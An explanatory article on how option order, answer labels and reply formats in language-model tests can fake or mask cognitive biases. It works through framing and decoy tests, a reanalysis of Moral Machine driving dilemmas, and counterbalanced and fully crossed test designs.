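# Option order, labels and answer formats mistaken for cognitive biases in language models

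## What a cognitive bias test asks of a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment or choice from a stated norm. Systematic errors lean in one direction, so they do not cancel out over many people or questions. Psychologists usually test for a bias with two versions of a short written problem, which differ in some detail that should not matter under the norm. If answers shift between the versions in a predictable direction, that is evidence of a bias.

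Problems of this sort are easy to give to large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave a classic one to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests for 30 biases, ran them on 20 models, and reported evidence of each bias in at least some of the models. More recently, Cherep et al. (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, adapted a human decision task for models that act as agents, making choices and using tools for a user.

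A model's reply can also depend on features of the question unrelated to the bias under test, such as which option came first or which letter labeled it. This dependence can look like a human-like bias or hide one. To tell the two apart, researchers need to be clear about what the norm is, what text the model received, and what kind of claim they want to make.

### The norms behind the tests

Framing tests are based on a norm that Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call invariance. If people recognize two versions of a problem as equivalent when they see them together, they should make the same choice when they see either one alone. The best-known test comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Subjects chose between two programs to combat a disease that threatens 600 people. One group of 152 chose between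 saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 saw the same programs described in terms of deaths: 400 people die for certain, or there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the first group, 28% chose the gamble, compared with 78% in the second. A framing effect is a change in choice like this one, caused by describing the same outcomes differently.

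Decoy tests are based on regularity, the norm that adding an option to a set should not make anyone more likely to choose an option that was already there. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, tested it on 153 business students with cars, beers, restaurants and other products, each described by two attributes. They began with two options, each better than the other on one attribute. They then added a third, the decoy, which was clearly worse than one of the two (the target) but not clearly worse than the other (the competitor). In one comparison, 44% of students chose a certain car when there was no decoy, and 66% chose it when a decoy made it the target. A decoy effect occurs when adding the decoy makes the target more likely to be chosen over the competitor.

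That definition concerns the target's share relative to the competitor's, which is slightly different from regularity, as Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025) explain in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*. A stricter norm, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer, and a chooser can break it without breaking regularity. Suppose the target and competitor start at 50% each, and adding a decoy changes the shares to 48% for the target, 42% for the competitor and 10% for the decoy. The target has gained on the competitor, but its own share has fallen. Reports of a decoy effect should therefore state whether the target's own share rose or only its share relative to the competitor's.

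Omission bias is a preference for not acting even when acting would lead to an equivalent outcome. Calling this preference a bias assumes the norm that only outcomes should count. That norm is more open to dispute than the other two, since many moral views hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes cognitive biases in general as a susceptibility to "supposedly irrelevant" factors. Option order is one such factor, so a model that picks whatever comes first is inconsistent and may be a poor adviser for that reason. But this inconsistency isn't evidence that the model treats losses differently from gains, or that it rates a product more highly when a similar but inferior one is also offered. To conclude that a model shares a particular human bias, a researcher has to show that the feature named in the norm caused the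 change in the model's answers.

### One item as the model receives it

The subjects of 1981 answered a questionnaire. A model receives a string of text. Here is the disease problem in lives-saved wording, in a layout close to the one that Jones and Steinhardt used:

> A deadly disease has infected 600 people. Choose Option A or Option B.
>
> Option A: 200 of them survive for certain.
>
> Option B: There is a 1/3 chance that all 600 survive and a 2/3 chance that none do.
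>
> Reply with one letter, A or B.

The lives-lost version changes only the two option lines, to "400 of them die for certain" and "There is a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do." Jones and Steinhardt gave no such reply instruction and instead ended their prompt with "Answer: Option", which makes a letter the natural continuation.

A language model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 on the item above, about 60 of every 100 random draws will be A. The process repeats for each further token of the reply.

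Researchers determine a model's choice in several ways. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, take the option letter with the highest probability as the answer. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, collect 40 one-letter replies to each item and calculate how often the model chose each side. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely about the options before choosing one, then use a second prompt to extract its choice. With this method, the model's final answer depends partly on the reasoning it has already written.

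Whichever method the researcher uses, the probability of "B" depends on the whole prompt, including the description of the gamble, the letter in front of it, its place below the other option, and the instruction to reply with a single letter. The researcher infers a preference for a program from the model's letter, but that inference is sound only to the extent that the program's content made the letter likely.

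### Artifacts

An artifact is an effect on the measured answer that comes from how the question is presented, not from what the options are. Brucks and Toubia (2025) use the word in much this sense in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge similarity, and varied the order of the options, their labels, the framing of the question and the request for a justification. All four affected every model's responses.

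Three preferences produce most of the artifacts in choice tasks, and the answer format affects how they show up.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position preference | A tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list | The model picks the first program, whether that is the sure one or the gamble |
| Label preference | A tendency to choose an option because of the letter, number or symbol attached to it | The model picks B, whichever program carries that letter |
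| Answer-word preference | A tendency to reply "yes" or "no" whichever course of action that word selects | The model replies "no" to "Should we treat the patient?" and "no" to "Should we withhold treatment?" |
| Answer format | The form in which the model must reply | One letter, yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7, or free text |

These preferences can be large. In *CogBias* (2026), three models picked the first option in 77% to 79% of trials, where chance would give 36.8%. A preference found in one format may not carry over to another. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to users' opinions, also checked the effect of option order. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini favored the first-listed option when it restated its view in open form, but the last-listed one when it had to answer yes or no or make a forced choice.

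The first option in the sample item is also labeled A, so a run of A replies could equally reflect a preference for the first position or for the label A. Swapping the two programs while keeping the labels in order does not separate these explanations, because each program changes both position and label.

### Level claims and contrast claims

How much an artifact matters depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. A level claim is about how often a model chooses something, for example "the model avoids risk" or "the model takes the gamble 30% of the time". A contrast claim is about how a model's choices differ between two versions of a task, for example "the model takes the gamble more often when the wording is about deaths". Framing effects and decoy effects are contrasts by definition. Itzhak and colleagues score them as the share of target choices in the altered version minus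 the share in the control version. Shares of 90% and 70% therefore give a bias score of 0.20.

An invented case shows the difference. Suppose that, going by content alone, a model would take the gamble in 30% of replies under lives-saved wording and 50% under lives-lost wording. Suppose also that in 40% of its replies it answers B regardless of content, and that the gamble is option B in both versions. The researcher will then observe

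- lives saved: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58%
- lives lost: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%

Anyone who looks only at the levels will conclude that this model prefers gambles, which is wrong for the first wording and at best doubtful for the second. The difference between the two wordings still has the right sign, although it has shrunk from 20 points to 12.

Now suppose that the gamble is option B in the lives-saved version and option A in the lives-lost version. The second figure drops to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the same model appears to have a framing effect of 28 points in the opposite direction to the human one. Comparing the two versions therefore gives some protection when the artifact favors the same option equally strongly in both, but not when the layout changes along with the wording.

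The original disease problem is sound in this respect. Tversky and Kahneman listed the sure program first in both versions, so a subject who always marked the first option would have chosen the sure program either way and contributed nothing to the 50-point shift. However, some of the 72% who chose the sure program in the first group may have done so because it came first. Decoy tests cannot keep the layout fully constant, because the control list has two options and the altered list has three.

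Comparisons between models mostly compare levels, so they have the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that keeping the option of interest in one fixed slot adds a constant, model-specific offset. A ranking of models by how often they chose that option would then partly reflect each model's bias toward that slot.

### Counterbalancing, and why repetition cannot replace it

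Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. People tend to favor the first option when reading a list and the last when hearing one, and a larger sample does not remove a habit that most of the sample shares. The standard remedy is counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position and under each label. If half the subjects see the sure program first and half see the gamble first, a general lean toward the first option helps each program equally often. Researchers can also compare the two halves to measure the lean.

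Researchers can easily apply the same remedy to models, because they can put every arrangement of an item to the same model in separate conversations. Human subjects remember their earlier answers. When Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again two weeks later without the decoy, they found only a small effect, and they suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. A model that starts a fresh conversation normally has no earlier answer to repeat. Jones and Steinhardt put the gamble in both positions and under both labels, A and B, for every combination of wording, population size and probability, which came to 704 prompts. Itzhak and colleagues used every possible order of the options in their decoy test.

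Scoring then needs an extra step, because the same letter can stand for different options. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), for instance, the first option was A and the second B under one mapping, and the reverse under the other. The researchers converted the letters back to options before pooling the results, and also kept separate figures for each mapping to check for label effects.

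Running one fixed prompt many times reduces random noise but does not remove the effect of a preference for a position or label. If the prompt leads to the gamble with probability *p*, the share of gambles in *N* independent replies has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). With *p* at one half, that is about 0.08 for 40 replies and 0.008 for 4,000. As *N* grows, the share converges on *p*, which is the probability of choosing the gamble *given this exact prompt*, with these letters in this order. Any position or label preference is already included in *p*, so more replies measure the combined effect more precisely without separating its causes. When the software always takes the most probable token, repetition helps even less because the replies are nearly all the same.

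Won and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the same dilemma forty times, twenty with the original labels and twenty with the labels swapped. It answered B every time. Someone who had run only the first arrangement would have mistaken the twenty identical answers for a firm commitment to one side. On the same dilemma, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, changed its letter when the labels were swapped and chose the same side in 93% of replies.

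A model that always picks the first option is like a student who marks the first answer without reading the question. Giving the student the same exam again produces the same answers. If the options are swapped on half the papers, the student picks each one exactly 50% of the time. This is fairer because neither option benefits from being listed first, but a student who read every question and was truly torn would get the same result. A counterbalanced average should therefore be reported with the results for each order.

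Changing the wording of the prompt is a partial substitute. Columbia Business School (2025), describing Brucks and Toubia's work, reports that models consistently favor the first option and that pooling the answers to several differently worded prompts cancels out this bias. Whether that works in a given test depends on what the rewording changes. If ten paraphrases of the disease problem all list the sure program first, as option A, the pooled answers will still reflect any preference the model has for the first position or the letter A.

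## How order and label preferences create or hide an apparent bias

The invented model in the last section answered B in a fixed 40% of its replies, whatever the options were, so it could never choose A more than 60% of the time, however good A was. A more realistic model picks a clearly better option wherever it is listed, and relies on position or label when the options are about equally good. A logistic choice model behaves this way. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of choosing the gamble.

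Let *a* stand for the appeal of the gamble compared with the sure program, and *b* for the pull toward whatever is listed as option B. Then

- with the gamble as option B, the log-odds of choosing it are *a* + *b*
- with the gamble as option A, they are *a* − *b*

Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), so log-odds of 0 give 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

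The log-odds scale suits language models because they compute a score for every possible next token. If A and B are the only possible replies, the log-odds of B are B's score minus A's, so a preference that adds a constant to B's score adds the same constant to the log-odds. Here *b* combines position and label preference, and separating them requires a crossed design, which varies position and label independently.

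### Effects made of nothing

A model that is indifferent between the two programs (*a* = 0) but has a pull of 1.5 toward B will pick the gamble 82% of the time if the gamble is always option B. A researcher who looks only at that figure will report that the model is risk-seeking. If the gamble is always option A, the figure will be 18%, and the researcher will report that the model is risk-averse. A pull of this size is realistic, because the first-option preference of the three models in *CogBias* works out to about 1.8 above chance in log-odds.

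If the gamble is option A in the lives-saved version and option B in the lives-lost version, the same indifferent model chooses it 18% of the time under the first wording and 82% under the second. This looks like a framing effect of 64 percentage points, in the same direction as the human effect and larger than the one Tversky and Kahneman found, even though the wording has no influence on the model's choices. Few researchers would choose this layout deliberately, but a script that shuffles the options once for each prompt and then reuses that order will produce mismatched layouts for half of all pairs. In a test with only a few items, the mismatches may not balance out.

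A mismatch can also cancel a real effect. Suppose the lives-lost wording raises the log-odds of choosing the gamble by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. Without any pull, choices of the gamble would rise from 38% to 62%. If the model also has a pull of 0.5 toward B, and the gamble is listed as B in the lives-saved version and as A in the lives-lost version, the log-odds are 0 both times. The researcher sees the gamble chosen 50% of the time in both versions and reports no framing effect.

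A fixed layout prevents all this only if the pull is equally strong under both wordings, and it may not be. If the pull on an indifferent model were 1.5 under one wording and 2.5 under the other, the rates would be 82% and 92%, a spurious effect of 10 points. Running both orders removes this effect too, because the indifferent model then averages 50% under each wording.

### Saturation

Averaging works less well when there is a real effect and the pull toward B is strong, as when the real shift stays at 1 in log-odds but the pull rises to 4.

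| Condition | Lives saved | Lives lost | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 | 1 |
| Pull of 4, gamble as B | 97.1% | 98.9% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Pull of 4, gamble as A | 1.1% | 2.9% | 1.8 | 1 |
| Pull of 4, average of both orders | 49.1% | 50.9% | 1.8 | 0.07 |

The choice rates are saturated, meaning they are so close to 0% or 100% that a real effect can hardly move them. Averaging the two orders cancels the order preference and gives a rate near 50%, the same as for a model unaffected by order or wording. But the averaged rates don't show that saturation has shrunk the framing effect from 24.5 percentage points to under 2. Researchers can recover the full log-odds shift of 1 only if they calculate the log-odds within each order before averaging. If they average the percentages first and then convert, they get 0.07.

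Recovering the shift this way takes many replies. With 40 replies per wording and the gamble at B, a researcher would get on average about one A reply under the lives-saved wording and fewer than one under the lives-lost wording. In nearly two runs out of three, the lives-lost replies will include no A, so the estimated log-odds of choosing the gamble will be infinite. Estimating the shift of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 140 replies per wording when there is no pull toward B and about 2,000 when the pull is 4. A researcher can avoid this sampling problem by reading the probabilities of the two letters directly, if the software exposes them.

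Sampling settings can make saturation worse. Temperature, which controls how random the draws are, divides all the scores before a token is drawn. At a temperature of 0.6, a pull of 1.5 acts like a pull of 2.5, and the indifferent model picks option B 92% of the time instead of 82%. Many systems also discard improbable tokens, for example by keeping only the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to 0.9. Under that rule, the model with a pull of 4 always answers B under both wordings, so the remaining 2-point difference between them disappears.

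### Moral preferences in driving dilemmas

The clearest published example of a preference created by the test comes from moral dilemmas. A second team rebuilt the test items and found the fault. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on driving dilemmas. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail.

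Each item described two cases. In one example, the car in Case 1 drives on and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal. In Case 2, it swerves into a barrier and kills the man, woman and boy inside the car. The model was asked which case was better for autonomous driving and told to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2".

Takemoto generated 50,000 such scenarios by constrained randomization but tested GPT-4 on only 10,000 of them to save money. The six main contrasts were more or fewer people, humans or pets, young or old, high or low social status, fit or less fit, and female or male. The other three were swerving or driving straight on, passengers or pedestrians, and lawful or unlawful crossing.

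The analysis estimated an average marginal component effect for each contrast. This is the change in the probability that a group is spared when one attribute changes, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. For example, a value of 0.5 for age means young characters were spared 50 percentage points more often than old ones.

Takemoto reported that most of the models, like people, broadly preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though the models' preferences were often stronger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the human pattern. Llama 2 favored larger groups, people of high status and passengers, slightly favored males, and was close to neutral between humans and pets. PaLM 2 was furthest from the human pattern and slightly favored smaller groups.

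### The relabeling that exposed the fault

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment with the same Llama 2 model and got nearly identical results. Among the 80% of replies that named a case, the model chose Case 1 in 53% and Case 2 in 47%, a split that looks harmless on its own.

They then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios. The model now either gave an invalid answer, typically that it could not choose between the two cases, or picked (B) almost every time. Its apparent moral preferences were almost entirely reversed.

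The reversal shows that the labels mattered. But a model that always picks the second option should show no preferences if the two groups in each contrast appear equally often in each slot, and this model showed strong ones. Oh and Demberg therefore examined the code that generated the scenarios and found that it had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two cases. Among items that contrasted numbers of people, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times.

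By those counts, a model that always answered "Case 1" would spare the larger group in 6,256 of 8,342 items (75%) and the smaller group in the other 25%. It would therefore appear to favor saving more lives by 50 percentage points. The same calculation applies to the remaining contrasts.

| Contrast | Group that Case 1 usually spares | Items where Case 1 spares it | Items where Case 1 spares the other group | Apparent preference |
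|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Larger group | 6,256 | 2,086 | 50 points |
| Species | Pets | 6,278 | 2,039 | 51 points |
| Age | Old | 6,385 | 2,071 | 51 points |
| Social status | High | 6,237 | 2,070 | 50 points |
| Fitness | Fit | 6,109 | 2,094 | 49 points |
| Gender | Males | 6,249 | 2,126 | 49 points |

A program that always printed "Case 1" without reading anything would appear to hold a full set of moral views, including a preference for saving the many over the few and pets over humans. These effects are as large as human ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) reports human preferences of about 0.5 for sparing the young and about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets. A program that always printed "Case 2" would appear to hold exactly the opposite views, which is why Llama 2's preferences flipped when the new labels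 led it to choose the second option.

In two of the secondary contrasts, the same side always appeared in Case 1. This was true of all 24,831 items in the passenger-pedestrian contrast and all 24,805 in the swerve-or-stay contrast. A preference for pedestrians therefore predicts the same answers as a preference for the case in which they appear.

Test designers can do the same check before paying for any replies. They can run the analysis on a file of answers that all name the first option, then on a file that all name the second. Any preference the analysis reports for these files comes from the test's design.

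### How much of the original result was artifact

The Llama 2 replication was far from the extreme of a model that always picks Case 1. If a model ignores content and picks Case 1 in 53% of replies, the three-to-one imbalance produces an apparent preference of only 0.06 × 0.5, or about 3 points. But bin Ahmad and Takemoto reported that Llama 2's preference for males was more than 10 points, so a uniform 53-to-47 tilt can't explain the whole pattern.

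A tilt that varies between kinds of scenario could do so, because leans in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall figure. A lean of 60 to 40 within the gender items alone would create about 10 points. The directions also fit, since according to Oh and Demberg the replicated model favored larger groups, the old, high status, the fit and males, which are five of the six preferences in the table above. On the sixth, species, Takemoto had found it nearly neutral. Content may still have some influence on these figures, but the original data cannot be used to determine how much.

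PaLM 2's reported preferences are a more striking match, but for a lean toward Case 2. Takemoto reported that it tended to spare smaller groups, humans, people of lower status, the less fit and females. A program that always printed "Case 2" would show all five preferences. PaLM 2's strongest reported preference was for pedestrians over passengers, and the generator had tied that contrast completely to one slot.

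When asked why it had saved the smaller group, PaLM 2 often replied, "Because this will result in the death of fewer people." Takemoto suggested this might be an overgeneralization from training data. The model may instead have chosen an option by its position and then written a stock justification for it. This is an inference from the direction of the published results, since Oh and Demberg did not retest PaLM 2.

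On a balanced set of scenarios, Oh and Demberg found that GPT-4 chose Case 1 in 32.77% of instances and Case 2 in 59.38%, so Case 2 made up about 64% of its valid answers. If GPT-4 favored Case 2 as strongly on the original set and ignored content, that set's imbalance would have produced about 14 points of apparent preference for humans, the young, females, smaller groups, people of low status and the less fit. On most contrasts, its real preferences were probably strong enough to outweigh an effect of that size. But for fitness, bin Ahmad and Takemoto report a GPT-4 preference of only 0.1 for overweight people over fit ones, which option order could easily have produced.

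### What remained after rebalancing

Oh and Demberg changed the generator so that each attribute had an equal chance of appearing in either case. In the new set, a program that always chose Case 1 would spare the larger group 4,098 times and the smaller group 4,263 times. It would show a preference of less than 2.5 points on each of the six main contrasts.

They ran eight models on this set. Two versions of OLMo, an openly released model, answered "Case 2" in 99% and 96% of scenarios. Because the data were balanced, this label preference no longer looked like a moral view, and both versions had effects close to zero on many contrasts. Both still favored passengers over pedestrians, and the counts behind that result show real saturation. The version that chose "Case 2" 96% of the time answered "Case 1" in 298 scenarios that set passengers against pedestrians, and 296 of those answers spared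 the passengers.

The balanced set contained about 25,000 such scenarios. If the model answered "Case 2" in all the others, it chose Case 1 in 2.4% of the scenarios where doing so would save passengers and in 0.02% of those where it would save pedestrians. The difference is about 5 in log-odds, although the 0.02% figure rests on only two replies. It is only 2.3 percentage points, so an analyst who looked only at the rates could easily have dismissed it.

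LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had more consistent preferences on several contrasts, but many of these preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported. On fitness and on swerving versus staying, Oh and Demberg found it hard to conclude that the models preferred either side.

Balanced data stop a slot preference from posing as a moral preference, but they do not show whether individual answers depend on content. So Oh and Demberg gave four open models each scenario in 16 formulations, which differed in labels, option order, separators and small points of wording. The share of scenarios in which a model gave the same answer every time was

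- 12.61% for LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct
- 1.28% for LLaMa3-8B-Instruct
- 0.01% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, or five scenarios
- none for Llama 2

This standard is strict because one unusual formulation can make a model fail an item. A model that answered by coin toss would meet it in about 0.003% of items. The largest model did far better than that but was still far from reliable.

Some of the changes in answers reflected label preferences. One formulation added the instruction "Never ever start your response with 'I'" to prevent refusals. Combined with the (A) and (B) labels, it changed nearly 97% of Llama 2's valid answers, whereas random answering would change about half. The figure was so high because the model mostly chose the first option, Case 1, under the original prompt and always chose the second, (B), under the new one.

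A finer test used about 1,000 scenarios for each of the six main contrasts, with the two groups differing only in that respect. An item counted as flipped if three formulations did not all produce the same choice, which would happen 75% of the time with random choices. For LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, the average flip rates were 16% for humans against pets, 22% for more lives against fewer, 45% for social status, 59% for age and for fitness, and 70% for gender. The first two preferences were largely stable, while the choices on gender were only slightly more consistent than chance. Reversing the labels while leaving the scenarios in place raised the flip rate for humans against pets to 54%.

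Mistral-7B-Instruct showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with 36% of items flipped for species and 30% for number of lives. The rewording tests did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so their preferences passed the check for balance but have not been checked for wording.

### When labels take over

Oh and Demberg also ran an easy version of the task, in which the pedestrians died in one case and everyone survived in the other. The larger models chose well and consistently, which showed that they could follow the instructions. Llama 2 was inconsistent even on this version. Oh and Demberg conclude that models tend to favor a particular label when they cannot make a moral judgment.

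The logistic model predicts this pattern. A pull of 1.5 toward the wrong option barely matters when the right one has an appeal of 6, because the net log-odds of 4.5 still give the right answer 99% of the time. The same pull decides most answers when the options are nearly equal. A good score on easy control items is therefore weak evidence that a test is free of position and label preferences. Dilemmas, framing problems and product choices are designed to have nearly equal options, so a pull affects them most.

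Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models cannot be upheld and that the models lack the capacity for complex moral reasoning. For Llama 2, the evidence supports discarding the reported preferences altogether. For the larger models, the second conclusion is stronger than the data support. A model that still chooses humans over pets under most changes of wording is responding to the content of the scenario on that contrast, even if its answers on gender and fitness are close to arbitrary. An overall verdict on a model's "moral preferences" would therefore leave out the ones that held up.

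### Takemoto's later work

The closest thing to a published reply is one sentence in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026). In a passage on limitations, Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg and acknowledges that other prompting strategies might give quantitatively different relationships, but writes, "we expect directional trends to remain consistent." The paper does not discuss the uneven placement of attributes. It refers readers to the original study for details of how the scenarios were generated and does not say whether the generator has since been corrected.

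This matters because the later studies make larger claims. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the method to 52 models in a paper that appeared a month after Oh and Demberg's, too soon to respond to it carefully. They reused the earlier results for the original four models and again asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2" as the answer. The 2026 study covers 75 model configurations and measures how far each model's nine effects are from the human ones. This distance falls by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size.

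If the scenarios are still unbalanced, part of that trend could come from fading label preferences. A model that chose at random would score zero on every contrast, and its distance from people would be roughly 1.1 to 1.2, going by the human values that bin Ahmad and Takemoto mention. They report distances of 1.2 to 1.5 for smaller models, so these models were no closer to human judgment than random choice, and some were further away. The cause could be real but unusual moral preferences, or a habit of picking one slot in an unbalanced set. If that slot is Case 1, the habit pushes the species, age and gender effects away from the human values. Re-running a few small models on balanced scenarios would show which explanation is right.

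In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, a separate group, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), avoided this fault by randomizing which outcome came first. They used the Moral Machine's own scenario code and tested models in ten languages. They found that almost all the models they evaluated departed greatly from human values. Llama 3 in particular preferred saving fewer people to saving more, a result that cannot have come from always putting each outcome in the same position.

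Randomization does not remove every artifact, though. The study's prompt asked the model to choose scenario "1" or "2", and each scenario described whom the car would hit. If a model instead gave the number of the group to save, its measured preferences would be reversed in either order. Each pair of scenarios also appeared in only one order, so the data cannot show how often swapping them would have changed an individual answer.

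The models that Takemoto first tested and that Oh and Demberg re-examined all date from 2023 and 2024, and several generations have followed. Their leans toward Case 1 or (B) are weak evidence about current systems, and the larger models in the reanalysis were already steadier than the small ones. Newer models can still have such leans, though, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time it was given one dilemma. Because the original driving scenarios have a three-to-one imbalance, a model that answered B to every one of them would still appear to prefer humans to pets and the few to the many.

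## Separating position from label with crossed designs

One version of OLMo answered "Case 2" in 99% of Oh and Demberg's balanced scenarios. This may reflect a preference for the label "Case 2" or for the second position, since Case 1 was always listed first. Most tests of option order have the same ambiguity. For example, *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each exam question through the slots A, B, C and D and found that some models avoided D. The paper acknowledges that this method "cannot separate token-level and positional bias", meaning label preference and position preference.

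New labels may remove a model's preference for a label, but they will not remove its preference for a position. Two studies may also disagree only because they use different labels.

### Four forms for two options

For the disease problem, a crossed design has four forms.

| Form | First line | Second line | Place and label of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: sure program | B: gamble | Second, B |
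| 2 | A: gamble | B: sure program | First, A |
| 3 | B: sure program | A: gamble | Second, A |
| 4 | B: gamble | A: sure program | First, B |

Ordinary counterbalancing uses only forms 1 and 2. Suppose that a model has no preference between the programs but leans equally strongly toward the first option and toward the letter B. In forms 1 and 2 the two leans cancel, so the model picks the gamble 50% of the time in both and appears to have no order preference. If each lean shifts the log-odds by 1, the model picks the gamble 12% of the time in form 3 and 88% in form 4.

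With all four forms, we can measure the position preference by comparing forms 2 and 4, where the gamble comes first, with forms 1 and 3. We can measure the label preference by comparing forms 1 and 4, where the gamble is B, with forms 2 and 3. Comparing forms 1 and 2 with forms 3 and 4 shows whether the model chooses the gamble more or less often when the labels run B, A. A large difference there would mean that the unusual label order is itself changing the model's choice between the programs.

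*StylisticBias* (2026), a study of social bias in models that process images, ran each of these four forms with three random seeds, which made 12 prompts for each image-question pair.

### Random order, rotation and full crossing

Researchers have several cheaper designs to choose from. The table counts calls for 50 items, two wordings and ten samples of each form.

| Design | Forms with two options | Calls | Forms with four options | What it separates |
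|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed order | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | Nothing |
| Random order, labels in sequence | Drawn for each call | 1,000 or more | Drawn for each call | Content from slot, on average |
| Rotation, labels in sequence | 2 | 2,000 | 4 | Content from slot, within each item |
| Every order, labels in sequence | 2 | 2,000 | 24 | The same, and balances neighbors |
| Full crossing of order and labels | 4 | 4,000 | 576 | Content, position and label |

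A slot here is a place together with the label that belongs to it.

Randomizing the order adds no calls, but it balances the options only on average. If a script draws a new order for each of ten replies, then in about 11% of items one of the two options will come first at least eight times. This imbalance hardly affects an average over many items, but it can badly distort the result for a single item. The script also has to save the order it drew so that researchers can measure the order preference afterward. Drawing the label order separately produces all four forms in roughly equal numbers, which is enough to estimate both preferences over a whole test.

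Rotation moves the last option to the top and repeats this until every option has been in every slot. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, recommended it because *n* options need only *n* versions of the question, while running every order takes *n*! (24 for four options and 120 for five). Rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, which is a drawback if a model compares neighbors. With two options, rotation covers every order.

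A rotated test also measures the slot preference. Rotation gives each letter the same contents, so any remaining unevenness in how often a model chooses each letter is its preference for that slot. *DiSCo* (2026), a test of cultural preferences, found that most letters received within 5 points of an even 25% of answers after four rotations, with up to 28.3% for B. The paper takes this as confirmation that rotation controls the letter preference, but the result shows that the preference was small, since rotation does not reduce it.

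With four options, the contents and the labels can each be ordered in 24 ways, so full crossing takes 576 forms. Rotating contents and labels separately reduces this to 16 forms, which still put every option in every place under every letter. If the preferences for position and label simply add up, four forms based on a Graeco-Latin square are enough. In this arrangement, each option appears once in every place and once with every letter, and each letter appears once in every place. No such square exists for two options, so they also need four forms.

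The framing test with two options takes 4,000 calls (50 items × 2 wordings × 4 forms × 10 replies). A researcher who already planned to collect 40 replies to each item in each wording can take ten from each form instead of 40 from one, without making more calls, and the average will be at least as precise. In each wording, the comparison between "gamble first" and "gamble second" then uses 1,000 replies per side, which gives a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points for those 50 items. If the software always takes the most probable token, one sample of each form (400 calls) works almost as well, and the money saved is better spent on more items.

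*GYROval* put each of its scenarios to most models 30 times at a temperature of zero, always in the same order. The response that raised a model's score was option 2 in 129 of the 141 items where a check of the wording could identify it, so a lean toward option 2 would raise the score. Collecting 15 replies in each order would have revealed such a lean without increasing the total. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but its records omit the sample size and the models used, and the researchers now plan a rerun in both orders. They also cite Wang and colleagues, who compared two ways of spending $6.38 on GPT-4 as a judge. Repeated sampling alone gave 60.9% agreement with the reference judgments, while fewer samples with balanced positions gave 62.5%, a small gain at no extra cost.

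### A full crossing with GPT-4

The most thorough published crossing is the one by Brucks and Toubia in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. Each prompt showed three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first. They varied five things independently:

- labels: letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *)
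- which of the two labels came first
- which of the two sets came first
- the question: which set is "closer", or which is "farther"
- whether the model had to explain its answer

This makes 2⁵ = 32 forms. They ran every form on 180 triplets of sets, 30 from each of six categories, for 5,760 prompts. GPT-4 (June 2023 version, temperature zero) gave a usable answer to 5,447 of them. A responder that looked only at the contents would pick the first option half the time and each label half the time.

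| Model | First option | B over C | % over * |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 53.2% | 64.1% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 63.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
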